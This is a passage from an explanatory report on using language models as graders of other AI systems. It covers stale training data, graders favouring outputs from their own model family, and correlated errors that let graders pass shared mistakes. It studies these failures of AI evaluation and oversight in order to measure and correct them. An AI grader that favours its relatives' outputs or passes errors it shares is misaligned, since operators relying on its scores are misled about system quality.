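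| Base model | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | −3.2 | 4.0 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | Both | −3.5 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Mistral 24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 |
| Mistral 24B | Both | −6.2 | 5.9 |

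Every weak-trained grader did worse on the strong group's responses, but training probably wasn't the main cause. The same base models without training also lost between 2.7 and 4.7 points, with an average loss of 3.5, almost the same as the trained graders' 3.6. A likely reason is that stronger models' wrong answers are more convincing, which makes them harder for any grader to catch.

RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that training data goes stale, because it compares two graders on the same responses. It was positive in all nine cases and averaged 4.1 points. On MMLU-Pro, where the researchers tested only the two models made by Mistral, it ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points. The loss therefore depends on the subject, so an insurer can't use these figures to estimate its own loss.

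Training on old data was still much better than no training. On strong maths responses, weak-trained graders beat their untrained base models by 6 to 28 points. Switching to new training data did little harm to how well graders judged old responses. On weak responses, strong-trained graders scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than weak-trained graders.

Graders lost more accuracy on unfamiliar questions. Singh, Xu and colleagues compared graders' accuracy on new responses to training questions with their accuracy on questions they had never seen. On maths, accuracy was 2.1 to 10.2 points lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons and 0.6 points higher in the other. On MMLU-Pro, it was lower in all 12 comparisons. Untrained models' accuracy changed by less than two points, so the loss seems to come from training. The graders had probably learned something about particular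 questions as well as how to judge responses.

### Whether a narrow grader is enough

An insurer that only grades claims replies one at a time doesn't need a grader that can also compare essays, so much of the evidence from Huang and colleagues' cross-tests is irrelevant to it. Narrow training can even help. The strong-trained Mistral 24B grader with the combined method scored 81.3% on questions it had seen and 71.1% on unseen ones. If the insurer tests every version of its assistant on the same 500 customer messages, training the grader on earlier replies to those messages could make its grades more accurate.

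A grader trained on a deployment's own data works as long as the messages, the assistant and the rules stay much the same. But organisations often grade a system because they are about to change it. When the insurer checks whether a new model is safe to release, it will use a grader trained on the old model's mistakes. Where the old model named a sum, the new one may instead reassure customers in ways that imply payment, and the grader may miss this.

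A deployment's rules also change. Suppose the insurer cuts the time customers have to report a loss from 60 days to 30. With a prompted grader, someone edits a line of the instructions. A trained grader may have been trained on thousands of replies that correctly gave the limit as 60 days, and it may keep passing that answer even if its instructions now give the limit as 30.

Rare cases are a problem even when nothing changes. If 2% of customers mention an injury, 3,000 marked replies include only about 60 such cases, and handlers may have marked only a few of those as failing. A grader that never applied the injury rule could lose very little overall accuracy. The insurer would need to collect or write more examples of these replies before training, and report the grader's results on them separately.

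### Keeping a trained grader adaptable

The simplest precaution is to vary the training data. Yu and colleagues rewrote the grading instructions with different roles, criteria and output styles, and used ordinary conversation for about a fifth of the training data so that the model would keep its general abilities. Their grader did about as well on conversation tests as the standard version of the same model.

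Facts that may change should go into the grader's input. Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM with reference answers, so that changing the reference could change the verdict without more training. However, graders did poorly when they were trained with references and tested without them, or the reverse. Zhu and colleagues fixed this by removing references from a random share of the training examples. The insurer could train its grader with several versions of the policy, so that the right verdict depends on the attached clause.

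Reinforcement learning may also help a grader transfer to a new format. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes graders that were trained to give yes-or-no verdicts on single images and then tested on choosing between two. The supervised grader did poorly in the new format, while the one trained by reinforcement learning did much better.

When the graded system changes, the organisation can train the existing grader further on new responses. Singh, Xu and colleagues tried this with DPO on the maths problems. They write that it nearly removed the advantage of retraining from scratch for two of the three base models, but the accuracies they list don't support that. The retrained graders were still 3.7 to 4.3 points ahead on strong responses. Further training clearly helped only Llama, by 3.3 points. It made one pass through the new data, while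 retraining made three, so a longer run might have done better.

Another remedy is to send the cases where a trained grader is less confident to a stronger model. Huang and colleagues estimated each trained grader's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible words, and had GPT-4 regrade the less confident half. Across four test sets, this raised JudgeLM's average from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%, for half the fees of grading everything with GPT-4. This method can't catch the trained grader's confident mistakes.

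Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, leave the model unchanged and adjust how much each criterion counts. They asked 21 graders to compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and to choose an overall winner. When two graders chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, leaving out two graders with severe position bias. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what mattered most. Cao and colleagues' method learns those priorities from labelled examples:

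probability that A wins = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which response has more of one attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. The constant b allows for a general lean towards one side, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Only b and the weights change. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs, with either 256 labels from each of 17 data sources or all 35,156 training labels:

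| Grader | Unchanged | Fine-tuned, 256 per source | Reweighted, 256 per source | Fine-tuned, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.8% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 73.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 72.0% |

With few labels, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning for all four graders, and fine-tuning made two of them worse. With all the labels, fine-tuning worked better for three of the four. This makes sense because fine-tuning can change how a grader assesses a response, while reweighting only changes how much each of its judgments counts. Reweighting can't help a grader tell whether a reply implies payment, for example. When graders chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time,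 so errors in assessing responses also matter.

Reweighting also needs many more requests, since comparing 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 per pair. Using only the six most influential attributes took 12 requests per pair and kept 70% to 87% of the gain from all the labels. The method helps little with the insurer's three rules, because a reply that breaks any of them fails regardless of the weights, but it could help the insurer choose between two replies that both pass.

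### Choosing between prompting and training

Most organisations should start with a prompted grader, because they can correct it quickly while they are still working out what they want. An early version of Wang's scheduling system approved only 2 of 49 caregivers because it treated mild preferences as strict requirements. A one-line change to the prompt raised the number approved to 40. Correcting the same mistake in a trained model would have required new data and another training run.

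Refining the criteria can also bring large gains without training. At LinkedIn, Le and colleagues started with a prompted grader whose kappa with expert labels was 0.67. They corrected labels and clarified the grading policy over four rounds, and kappa rose to 0.77. The first 0.04 of that gain came from correcting human labels that the grader had disagreed with. This favours the grader, because errors it shared with the labels would not have been reviewed. The team used only a few hundred expert-marked examples, so it could update them within hours of a policy change.

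Expert labels can also be included in the prompt as examples. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), adding 20 labeled cases to the prompt raised average agreement with experts from 0.80 to 0.86, though on only ten test cases. *JudgePanel* (2026) proposes adapting an already trained grader with 200 to 500 human labels, but given Cao and colleagues' results, it is worth checking whether so little data makes the grader worse.

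Training a grader is worth trying when the criteria have settled, thousands of reliable labels exist, and either the volume is very large or a well-prompted grader still falls short of the experts' standard. The insurer meets at most the second condition. It should use some of its marked replies to improve the prompt and keep the rest for testing.

If it does train a grader, it should compare the result with the best prompted grader on several held-out sets, which neither has used for training or tuning:

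| Held-out replies | Problem they can expose |
|---|---|
| New replies from the current assistant, about claims that aren't in the training data | Memorising particular claims |
| Types of claim that the training data leaves out | Poor performance on new questions |
| Replies from a newer model to familiar messages | Stale training data |
| Replies under a changed rule, with the new rule in the prompt | Ignoring instructions |
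| Pairs of replies that differ by one small edit | Relying on a cue that happens to predict the verdict |

The insurer should split its data by claim, because two replies about the same burst pipe are too similar for one to test what the grader learned from the other. Even a careful split can fail to reveal that a grader relies on a shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested graders on finding the step where an AI agent's work went wrong, using only tasks left out of their training. When the researchers extended the records without moving the error, the fine-tuned graders lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while an 8-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned lost 4.5. The fine-tuned graders relied partly on where the agent's reasoning stopped, and the ordinary held-out records didn't reveal this because they shared that pattern with the training data.

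A grading prompt can also overfit to the labels used to tune it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a team that repeatedly adjusted a grading prompt for a DeepSeek model to match 540 human labels. On 108 new cases, DeepSeek's weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, fell from 0.555 to 0.350. A Kimi model with the same prompt stayed at 0.71, and the team chose it as the main grader. Choosing between graders on a held-out set is likely to make the winner's score on that set a little too high, so the insurer needs fresh replies for the final test.

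## Whether graders favour outputs from their own model family

Suppose the insurer is choosing a new model for its claims assistant, with one candidate from developer A and one from developer B. The insurer's grader is also a model from developer A. It passes 84% of the first candidate's replies and 72% of the second's. The first candidate may write better replies, the grader may have a family preference, or both. A grader has a family preference if it scores outputs from its own model family higher than their quality warrants. A model family is a group of models that share a developer, a base model or training data. Researchers call this tendency self-preference when the outputs are the grader's own.

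### What a raw gap can't show

Either explanation, or a mixture of the two, could account for the 12-point gap. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may correctly choose its own answer over a much weaker model's every time, yet early measures of self-preference would count all those choices as bias. A small gap doesn't rule out bias either, because a grader that favours a weak system may raise that system's score only enough to match a better one's.

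Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, give an example where the raw scores mislead. They had Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B judge the same pairs of answers, one from each model. A panel of three models from other families gave Qwen's answers 54.5% of the wins, compared with 52.3% from Qwen itself and 50.0% from Llama. By the panel's standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama favoured its own by 4.5 points, whereas comparing only Qwen's and Llama's scores would suggest that Qwen favoured itself. The differences are small for 500 requests, and the panel matched people's choices on only 74 of 100 pairs in a separate check, so this is better treated as an illustration than as a finding about Qwen.

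The same measure can also make poor judgment look like bias. In the check against people, the panel gave Llama 3.1 8B 34% of the wins over the 70B version. If either model graded at random, it would give each 50%, so the 8B model would seem to favour itself by 16 points and the 70B model would seem biased against itself by the same amount. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference, with scores of 21.6 points for the 8B base model and 0.4 for the 70B one, but some of that difference may be because small models are worse graders.

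### Questions with a right answer

On questions with a known answer, nobody has to estimate quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks. They then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and calculated two figures for each grader:

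legitimate share = (times it chose its own right answer) / (times it chose its own answer)

harmful rate = (times it chose its own wrong answer) / (times only the other answer was right)

On the maths problems, Qwen 2.5 72B had a legitimate share of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be high because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose a grader's own answer is the right one in 95 of 100 pairs, and the grader chooses it in 94 of them. In the other five pairs, the other model is right, but the grader chooses its own answer four times. Its legitimate share is then 94 out of 98, or 96%, and its harmful rate is four out of five, or 80%.

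Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly prefer their own answers for good reason, but that when they are wrong they favour themselves more than weaker models do. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is less clear, because a model that believes a wrong answer would probably choose it whoever had written it. A grader that often picks its own wrong answers may therefore be repeating a mistake rather than showing self-preference. To isolate self-preference, a study would have to show the grader the same wrong answer in another model's words.

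Models that reasoned before giving a verdict had lower harmful rates, and those trained to reason at length had the lowest. Reasoning may help by letting a grader redo the problem and notice its mistake. The benefit is less clear on open-ended requests, where there is less to redo. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen 2.5 32B. The ordinary version favoured its own answers by 2.6 points, and the two reasoning versions by 4.8 and 0.6.

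Models that were better at the tasks also tended to be better graders, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three kinds of task. Chen, Wei and colleagues recommend testing how well a model does the work before using it as a grader. The insurer could have each possible grader draft replies to 50 customers. A model that often cites the wrong clause in its own drafts is more likely to accept that mistake in the drafts it grades.

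### Human scores as a control

Most deployments have no answer key. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores to control for quality instead. Nine models from four families answered 596 requests, some for summaries and some open-ended questions. Three trained annotators scored every answer for qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, and the same nine models graded all the answers too. The researchers then fitted a regression, which finds the numbers that best predict a grader's scores:

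grader's score = base + L + β × (human score) + γ × (own output) + λ × (same family)

L is how lenient the grader is toward all models, and β is how closely its scores follow human scores. "Own output" is 1 if the grader wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Same family" is 1 only if a different model from the grader's family wrote it. The base includes an adjustment for each quality being scored. When people rate two answers equally, γ is therefore the extra score a grader gives its own output, and λ is the extra score it gives outputs from other models in its family.

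In the researchers' illustration, which leaves out the other terms, the grader multiplies the human score by 0.8 (β) and adds 0.25 (γ) if the answer is its own. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the grader gives another model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

The estimates differed by grader:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores warranted.
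- Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference.
- Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than warranted, mainly because it was too harsh about whether they stuck to the source material.
- GPT and Claude graders favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not.

The effects were small in absolute terms but could change a ranking. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about as large as the self-preference effect.

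This method depends on accurate human scores. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28, partly because nearly all the scores were high. If the human scores miss some real differences in quality, the regression can attribute a strong model's higher scores for its own better answers to self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and found similar patterns when they replaced the human scores with scores from models in other families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both weaker models, and quality that the human scores missed is a less plausible explanation for that.

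### Every grader judging every system

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use an experimental design that removes most of the effect of answer quality. They tested four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A grader from each family compared every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 requests, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No model graded its own text. If a grader chose different winners in the two orders, the pair counted as a tie.

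Each family's support is the share of the available credit that a grader gave it, with half credit for a tie. A family's support from one grader can be split into three parts:

support = 0.5 + b + g

Here b is how strong the panel as a whole rates the family's answers, and g is the extra support from this particular pairing of grader and family. Family preference is a positive g when the two match. Comparing a grader's support for its own family with its support for the other three gives 4/3 × (b + g), which mixes quality with preference. Comparing its support for its own family with the *other graders'* support for that family gives 4/3 × g, because b is the same for every grader and cancels out.

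The two comparisons give very different pictures, shown here in percentages and percentage points:

| Family | Support from its own grader | Average support from the other graders | Family preference | Raw gap within its own grader's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

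Qwen's and Yi's graders each gave their own family 7.6 points of extra support. The raw gap makes Qwen's grader look badly biased and Yi's look impartial because it also reflects answer quality, and Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel while Yi's were the weakest.

The design shows that graders disagree along family lines, but not which of them is right. Qwen's grader could in principle detect real merits in Qwen's answers that the other three miss. Awuni and colleagues tested for this using blind human verdicts on 248 pairs. Adding those verdicts to their statistical model left the family effect almost unchanged, at 0.382 compared with 0.370 without them. But the two annotators had a kappa of only 0.482, so their verdicts are a rough control.

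These graders were also weak by current standards. They chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Gemma's did so in 78.8%. Those pairs count as ties, which hides any family preference in them. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average preference was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. But 21.1 isn't a better estimate, because these pairs are a selected group and some graders contribute far more of them than others. The study doesn't include closed models such as GPT or Claude.

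When one grader in the panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Some of those differences probably came from the graders' other habits rather than from favouring their own family. A panel of Gemma alone differed from the balanced panel on 58.3% of outcomes, largely because Gemma tended to choose whichever answer came first.

### Where studies found little preference

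Several of the biases measured above are close to zero. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no family preference in Llama or Mistral graders, and most of their graders showed less self-preference on summaries than on open-ended questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that strong models' preference for their own maths answers was almost entirely justified. Graders could check the summaries against the source articles, and the maths answers against solutions they could work out themselves.

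That could be good news for the insurer, whose rubric mostly covers clauses and referrals. But the pattern has exceptions. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-preference on logical correctness than on other qualities, even though correctness seems the easiest to check. Chen, Wang and colleagues also found near-zero self-preference in some large models on open-ended requests. *Play Favorites* used summaries from older datasets, and it suggests that the graders may have seen that material in training and learned to prefer the human versions.

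Family preference also varies with the source of the requests. Awuni and colleagues measured an average preference of 7.7 points on requests from two standard benchmarks and 3.9 points on WildBench, which collects difficult requests from real users. An organisation therefore can't rule out family preference from the kind of task alone, and a result for one grader is weak evidence about another.

### Why a grader might favour its relatives

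One proposed explanation is that models recognise their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) fine-tuned models until they could identify their own text almost perfectly. They found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it preferred that text. Recognising their own text can't be the whole explanation for family preference, because the graders in *Who Judges Matters* never saw text they had written. They might have mistaken a related model's text for their own, but a simpler explanation doesn't require them to identify the source at all.

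One explanation is that a grader favours text to which it assigns a high probability. A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the text before it, and models with similar training tend to assign high probability to the same wording. Awuni and colleagues measured these probabilities on the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the grader's own family and −1.38 for the others. The difference of 0.69 means that the grader assigned about twice the probability to its own family's tokens, since e^0.69 is roughly 2.

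Adding this measure to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The researchers don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Good writing may be more predictable, in which case the measure would partly reflect quality that a grader should reward.

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style while keeping the content nearly the same. Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the 70B model's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Training two models from different families on the same data also reduced self-preference in both. These results support the idea that graders respond to familiar wording, though the rewriting may also have removed real differences in clarity.

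The third mechanism is preference leakage, which Li, Sun and colleagues have studied and Awuni and colleagues describe as a related problem. It arises when the graded system learned from text that the grader or a related model wrote. Suppose the insurer has a GPT model write 10,000 sample replies and fine-tunes its assistant, a small Llama model, on them. The assistant's replies may then resemble GPT's, and a GPT grader could favour them for that reason, even though the two models come from different developers.

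The insurer can avoid this if it knows where its training data came from. But it usually can't check what a developer used to train the original model, so choosing a grader from another company is a sensible precaution but not a guarantee.

### When the alternative is human work

Some organisations use graders to decide whether an AI system does a job as well as the people who do it now. A grader that favours its own outputs would bias that decision towards replacing people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six recent models on everyday tasks at Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, but a grader that favoured AI work might still pass some of what they produced.

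An example from Epoch's October tests suggests one way graders could come to favour outputs from their own model family. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics and asked it to design a new one. Its chart was crammed with information, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. If a model crams a chart because it treats more information as better, it may well reward the same fault when it grades.

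Earlier models did prefer AI-written text to human writing. Futurism's *New Research Finds That ChatGPT Secretly Has a Deep Anti-Human Bias* describes a study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B chose between products, scientific papers or films from two descriptions, one written by a person and one by an AI. The models consistently chose the item with the AI's description. Thirteen human research assistants also preferred the AI's descriptions, but only slightly, so quality probably explains a small part of the models' preference. GPT-4 had the strongest preference for its own text.

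### A check with several graders and several systems

The insurer can measure the preference in its own deployment by combining these methods. It collects 200 customer messages and has three systems, from developers A, B and C, reply to each. Graders from the same three developers mark all 600 replies with the same rubric and policy documents. Claims handlers mark them too, without knowing which system wrote which reply. The pass rates might look like this:

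| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 84% | 72% | 74% |
| Grader B | 82% | 78% | 72% |
| Grader C | 88% | 76% | 80% |
| Claims handlers | 80% | 68% | 70% |

All three graders are more lenient than the handlers. Leniency towards everyone isn't family preference, so the insurer has to remove it:

family preference = (grader − handlers, on the grader's own family) − (average of grader − handlers, on the other families)

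Grader B passes 10 points more of system B's replies than the handlers do, but only 2 points more of each of the others, so its family preference is 10 − 2 = 8 points. The next table compares this measure with the raw gap, which is the pass rate a grader gives its own family minus the average it gives the other two:

| Grader | Raw gap | Family preference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84 − 73 = 11 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
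| B | 78 − 77 = 1 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| C | 80 − 82 = −2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

Grader A scored systems A and B 12 points apart, the same gap as in the handlers' scores, even though it looked like the most biased grader. Grader B favoured its own family's system, and looked fair only because this offset the system's weakness.

The insurer could save money by comparing each grader with the other two instead of with the handlers, whose marks are the expensive part. In this example, that would give preferences of 2.5, 8.5 and 4 points. Grader B would still look the worst, but grader A would seem slightly partial because the others favour their own systems. If all three graders undervalued the same system, the comparison might not show it at all.

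Two hundred messages can reveal only a large preference. If a grader and the handlers disagree on about 15% of replies, and the disagreements are independent, the margin of error on each figure is about plus or minus 6.5 points. Grader B's 8-point preference would just exceed it, but grader C's 2-point preference could easily be chance. Four times as many messages would halve the margin. The insurer needs that precision if two systems are close, but not if the handlers already prefer one of them by 20 points.

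If the graders compare replies in pairs instead, the insurer should show them each pair in both orders and report how often the winner changes. Awuni and colleagues show that a grader whose errors are random and unrelated to order can't reverse more than half of its verdicts on average, so a rate above half is a sign of position bias. The insurer should also treat a system trained on a grader's outputs as part of that grader's family.

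To find out whether the assistant writes as well as its staff, the insurer can add a fourth column of replies written by claims handlers and have other handlers mark them. If, compared with the handlers' marks, the grader is more generous to the AI systems' replies than to the staff's, it would make the assistant look more ready to replace staff than it is.

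## Mistakes that the grader and the graded system share

A grader that doesn't favour its own model family can still pass a wrong reply if it would have made the same mistake. Suppose a customer tells the insurer's assistant that water has seeped behind her bath for months and rotted the floor. Many home policies exclude gradual leaks, but this insurer's policy covers them. Without looking up the clause, the assistant tells her she can't claim. The insurer's grader comes from another developer and doesn't have the policy. It learned the usual rule from much the same public text as the assistant, so it passes the reply. It would have passed the same reply from a claims handler, so this isn't favouritism.

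Two models have correlated errors if they make mistakes on the same items more often than expected by chance. Repeated grading won't reveal a mistake that the grader shares with the graded system, and the grader's explanation will seem sensible to anyone who knows only the usual rule.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used existing answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042. On average, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. If the models had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

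Some of the excess agreement probably comes from the questions. A tempting wrong option attracts many models, and this is a problem for graders because deployments have tempting wrong answers too. But if the leaderboard's answer key is mistaken, good models will also agree on correct answers that are scored as wrong.

The researchers then used a regression to find out which pairs matched most. The table shows how many percentage points each characteristic added to the rate of matching wrong answers:

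| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different developers both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A regression predicts that this rises to about 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate, even if they have different developers. A strong grader is therefore likely to share many of a strong system's mistakes.

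Individual pairs of models can agree much more often. Two related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.9%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

The study also included a task closer to grading, in which 20 models scored how well CVs fitted job descriptions. If two models of average accuracy came from different companies, their errors relative to human scores correlated at about 0.65. This figure may be somewhat too high, because a mistake in a human score counts as the same error for every model.

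### What shared mistakes do to a score

Imagine a grader that answers each question itself and passes the graded system's answer only if it matches. The grader is right on 80% of questions. It grades a weak system that is right on 60% and a strong one that is right on 90%:

| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58% | 78% |
| Only the grader right | 22% | 2% |
| Only the system right | 2% | 12% |
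| Both wrong | 18% | 8% |

The grader passes every answer that both get right. It also passes some answers that both get wrong, depending on m, the share of those on which the two give the same wrong answer:

measured accuracy = (both right) + m × (both wrong)

If m is 60%, the average on Helm, the weak system scores 58 + 0.60 × 18 = 68.8%, which is 8.8 points too high. If m is 97%, as for the two Llama models, it scores 75.5%. With m at 60%, the strong system scores 78 + 0.60 × 8 = 82.8%, which is 7.2 points too low, because the grader fails the 12% of answers that only the system gets right. The grader therefore measures a difference of 14 points between the systems when the true difference is 30.

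Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used real models' answers as the answer key. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones. An organisation that keeps its old grader when it upgrades its assistant may therefore underestimate the improvement.

Shared mistakes can also look like family preference. Suppose two systems are both right on 60% of questions and otherwise match the weak system in the table. One is related to the grader and has an m of 97%, while the other has an m of 60%. The grader scores them 6.7 points apart without favouring either system's wording. This gap would show up as family preference in the insurer's comparison with claims handlers. Rewriting both systems' replies in the same style wouldn't remove it, because the wrong content would still be there.

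The damage is different if the organisation uses the grader as a filter and releases only the answers that pass. With m at 60%, filtering raises the share of the weak system's released answers that are right from 60% to 84% (58 of every 68.8). For the strong system, the share rises from 90% to 94%. But if m is 97%, only 91% of the strong system's released answers are right, so filtering barely improves accuracy.

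A real grader may accept an answer it wouldn't have given, or notice its own mistake when it reads a good argument. The arithmetic therefore shows how shared mistakes distort scores, but not how large the error will be in a particular deployment.

### Newer graders and open-ended work

The leaderboard models are now old, and few deployments consist of multiple-choice questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as graders that chose the better of two responses. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same pairs.

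If two graders are each wrong on 8% of pairs and err independently, they will both be wrong on 0.64%. The three graders in the study made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. At that rate, the two graders in this example would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs. The errors of five small open-weight graders had a correlation of only 0.20, although those graders were much less accurate.

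Strong graders might share errors simply because they get only the hardest pairs wrong. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and found almost the same correlation. But they measured difficulty by how the small graders did, and different pairs may be hard for large models.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 84 verdicts on essays, dialogues and chatbot replies in which Jev, a fast model that returns probabilities instead of text, was confident but wrong. Three ordinary LLM graders repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors had been independent. Using each vendor's more expensive model barely changed this. But many of these verdicts were debatable. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 items, and they had disagreed on 62 of those.

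Both studies compare graders with other graders. They show that correlated errors have persisted in newer models and on open-ended work, but they don't show how often a grader misses the graded system's mistake because it makes the same mistake itself.

### A grader from another family

Lu, Teehan and colleagues measured that more directly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open-weight models on nine sets of questions, from Sudoku to social science. The models graded their own answers, answers from their own family and answers from other families. The researchers calculated how much more accurate a system would become if it kept trying until the grader accepted an answer:

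verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (system's own accuracy)

Gains were smallest when a model graded itself and usually largest when it graded a model from another family. Models that were better at the tasks were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and related models, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

One reason may be that recent models already check their work before they answer, so a second check by the same model finds little more. The researchers found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from two older model families.

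A model that agrees with its own earlier work is not necessarily a good checker. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of the clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed in a separate dataset. This is a correlation in one field, but it is a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as evidence that the work is right.

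Family is only a rough guide to how similar two models are. Lu and colleagues also compared the text of the models' solutions, and found that graders accepted more wrong answers from models that wrote similar solutions, even across families. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity from the models' choices on multiple-choice questions:

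similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This similarity measure has the same form as kappa, but its expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

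Nine graders then marked free-text answers to the same questions without a reference answer. They gave higher scores to systems more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation was due to accuracy, since a good system tends to resemble a good grader. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B got 41% right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51% right.

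Using a grader from a different model family may help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar ability from other developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.40 between Google's Gemini graders and at 0.42 between leading graders from different providers. On that evidence, switching between leading developers would not have made errors less correlated. Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from changing families, but their largest model had 72 billion parameters, and they compared graders with the systems being graded rather than with other graders.

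### A second model that audits the first

Instead of replacing its grader, an organisation can have a second model review the grader's reasoning and give the final verdict. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested this on multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that experts recommend option B. The auditor saw the question, the cue and the first model's full reasoning, but no warning about bias. The table shows how often the final answer was right, based on about 200 answers per figure:

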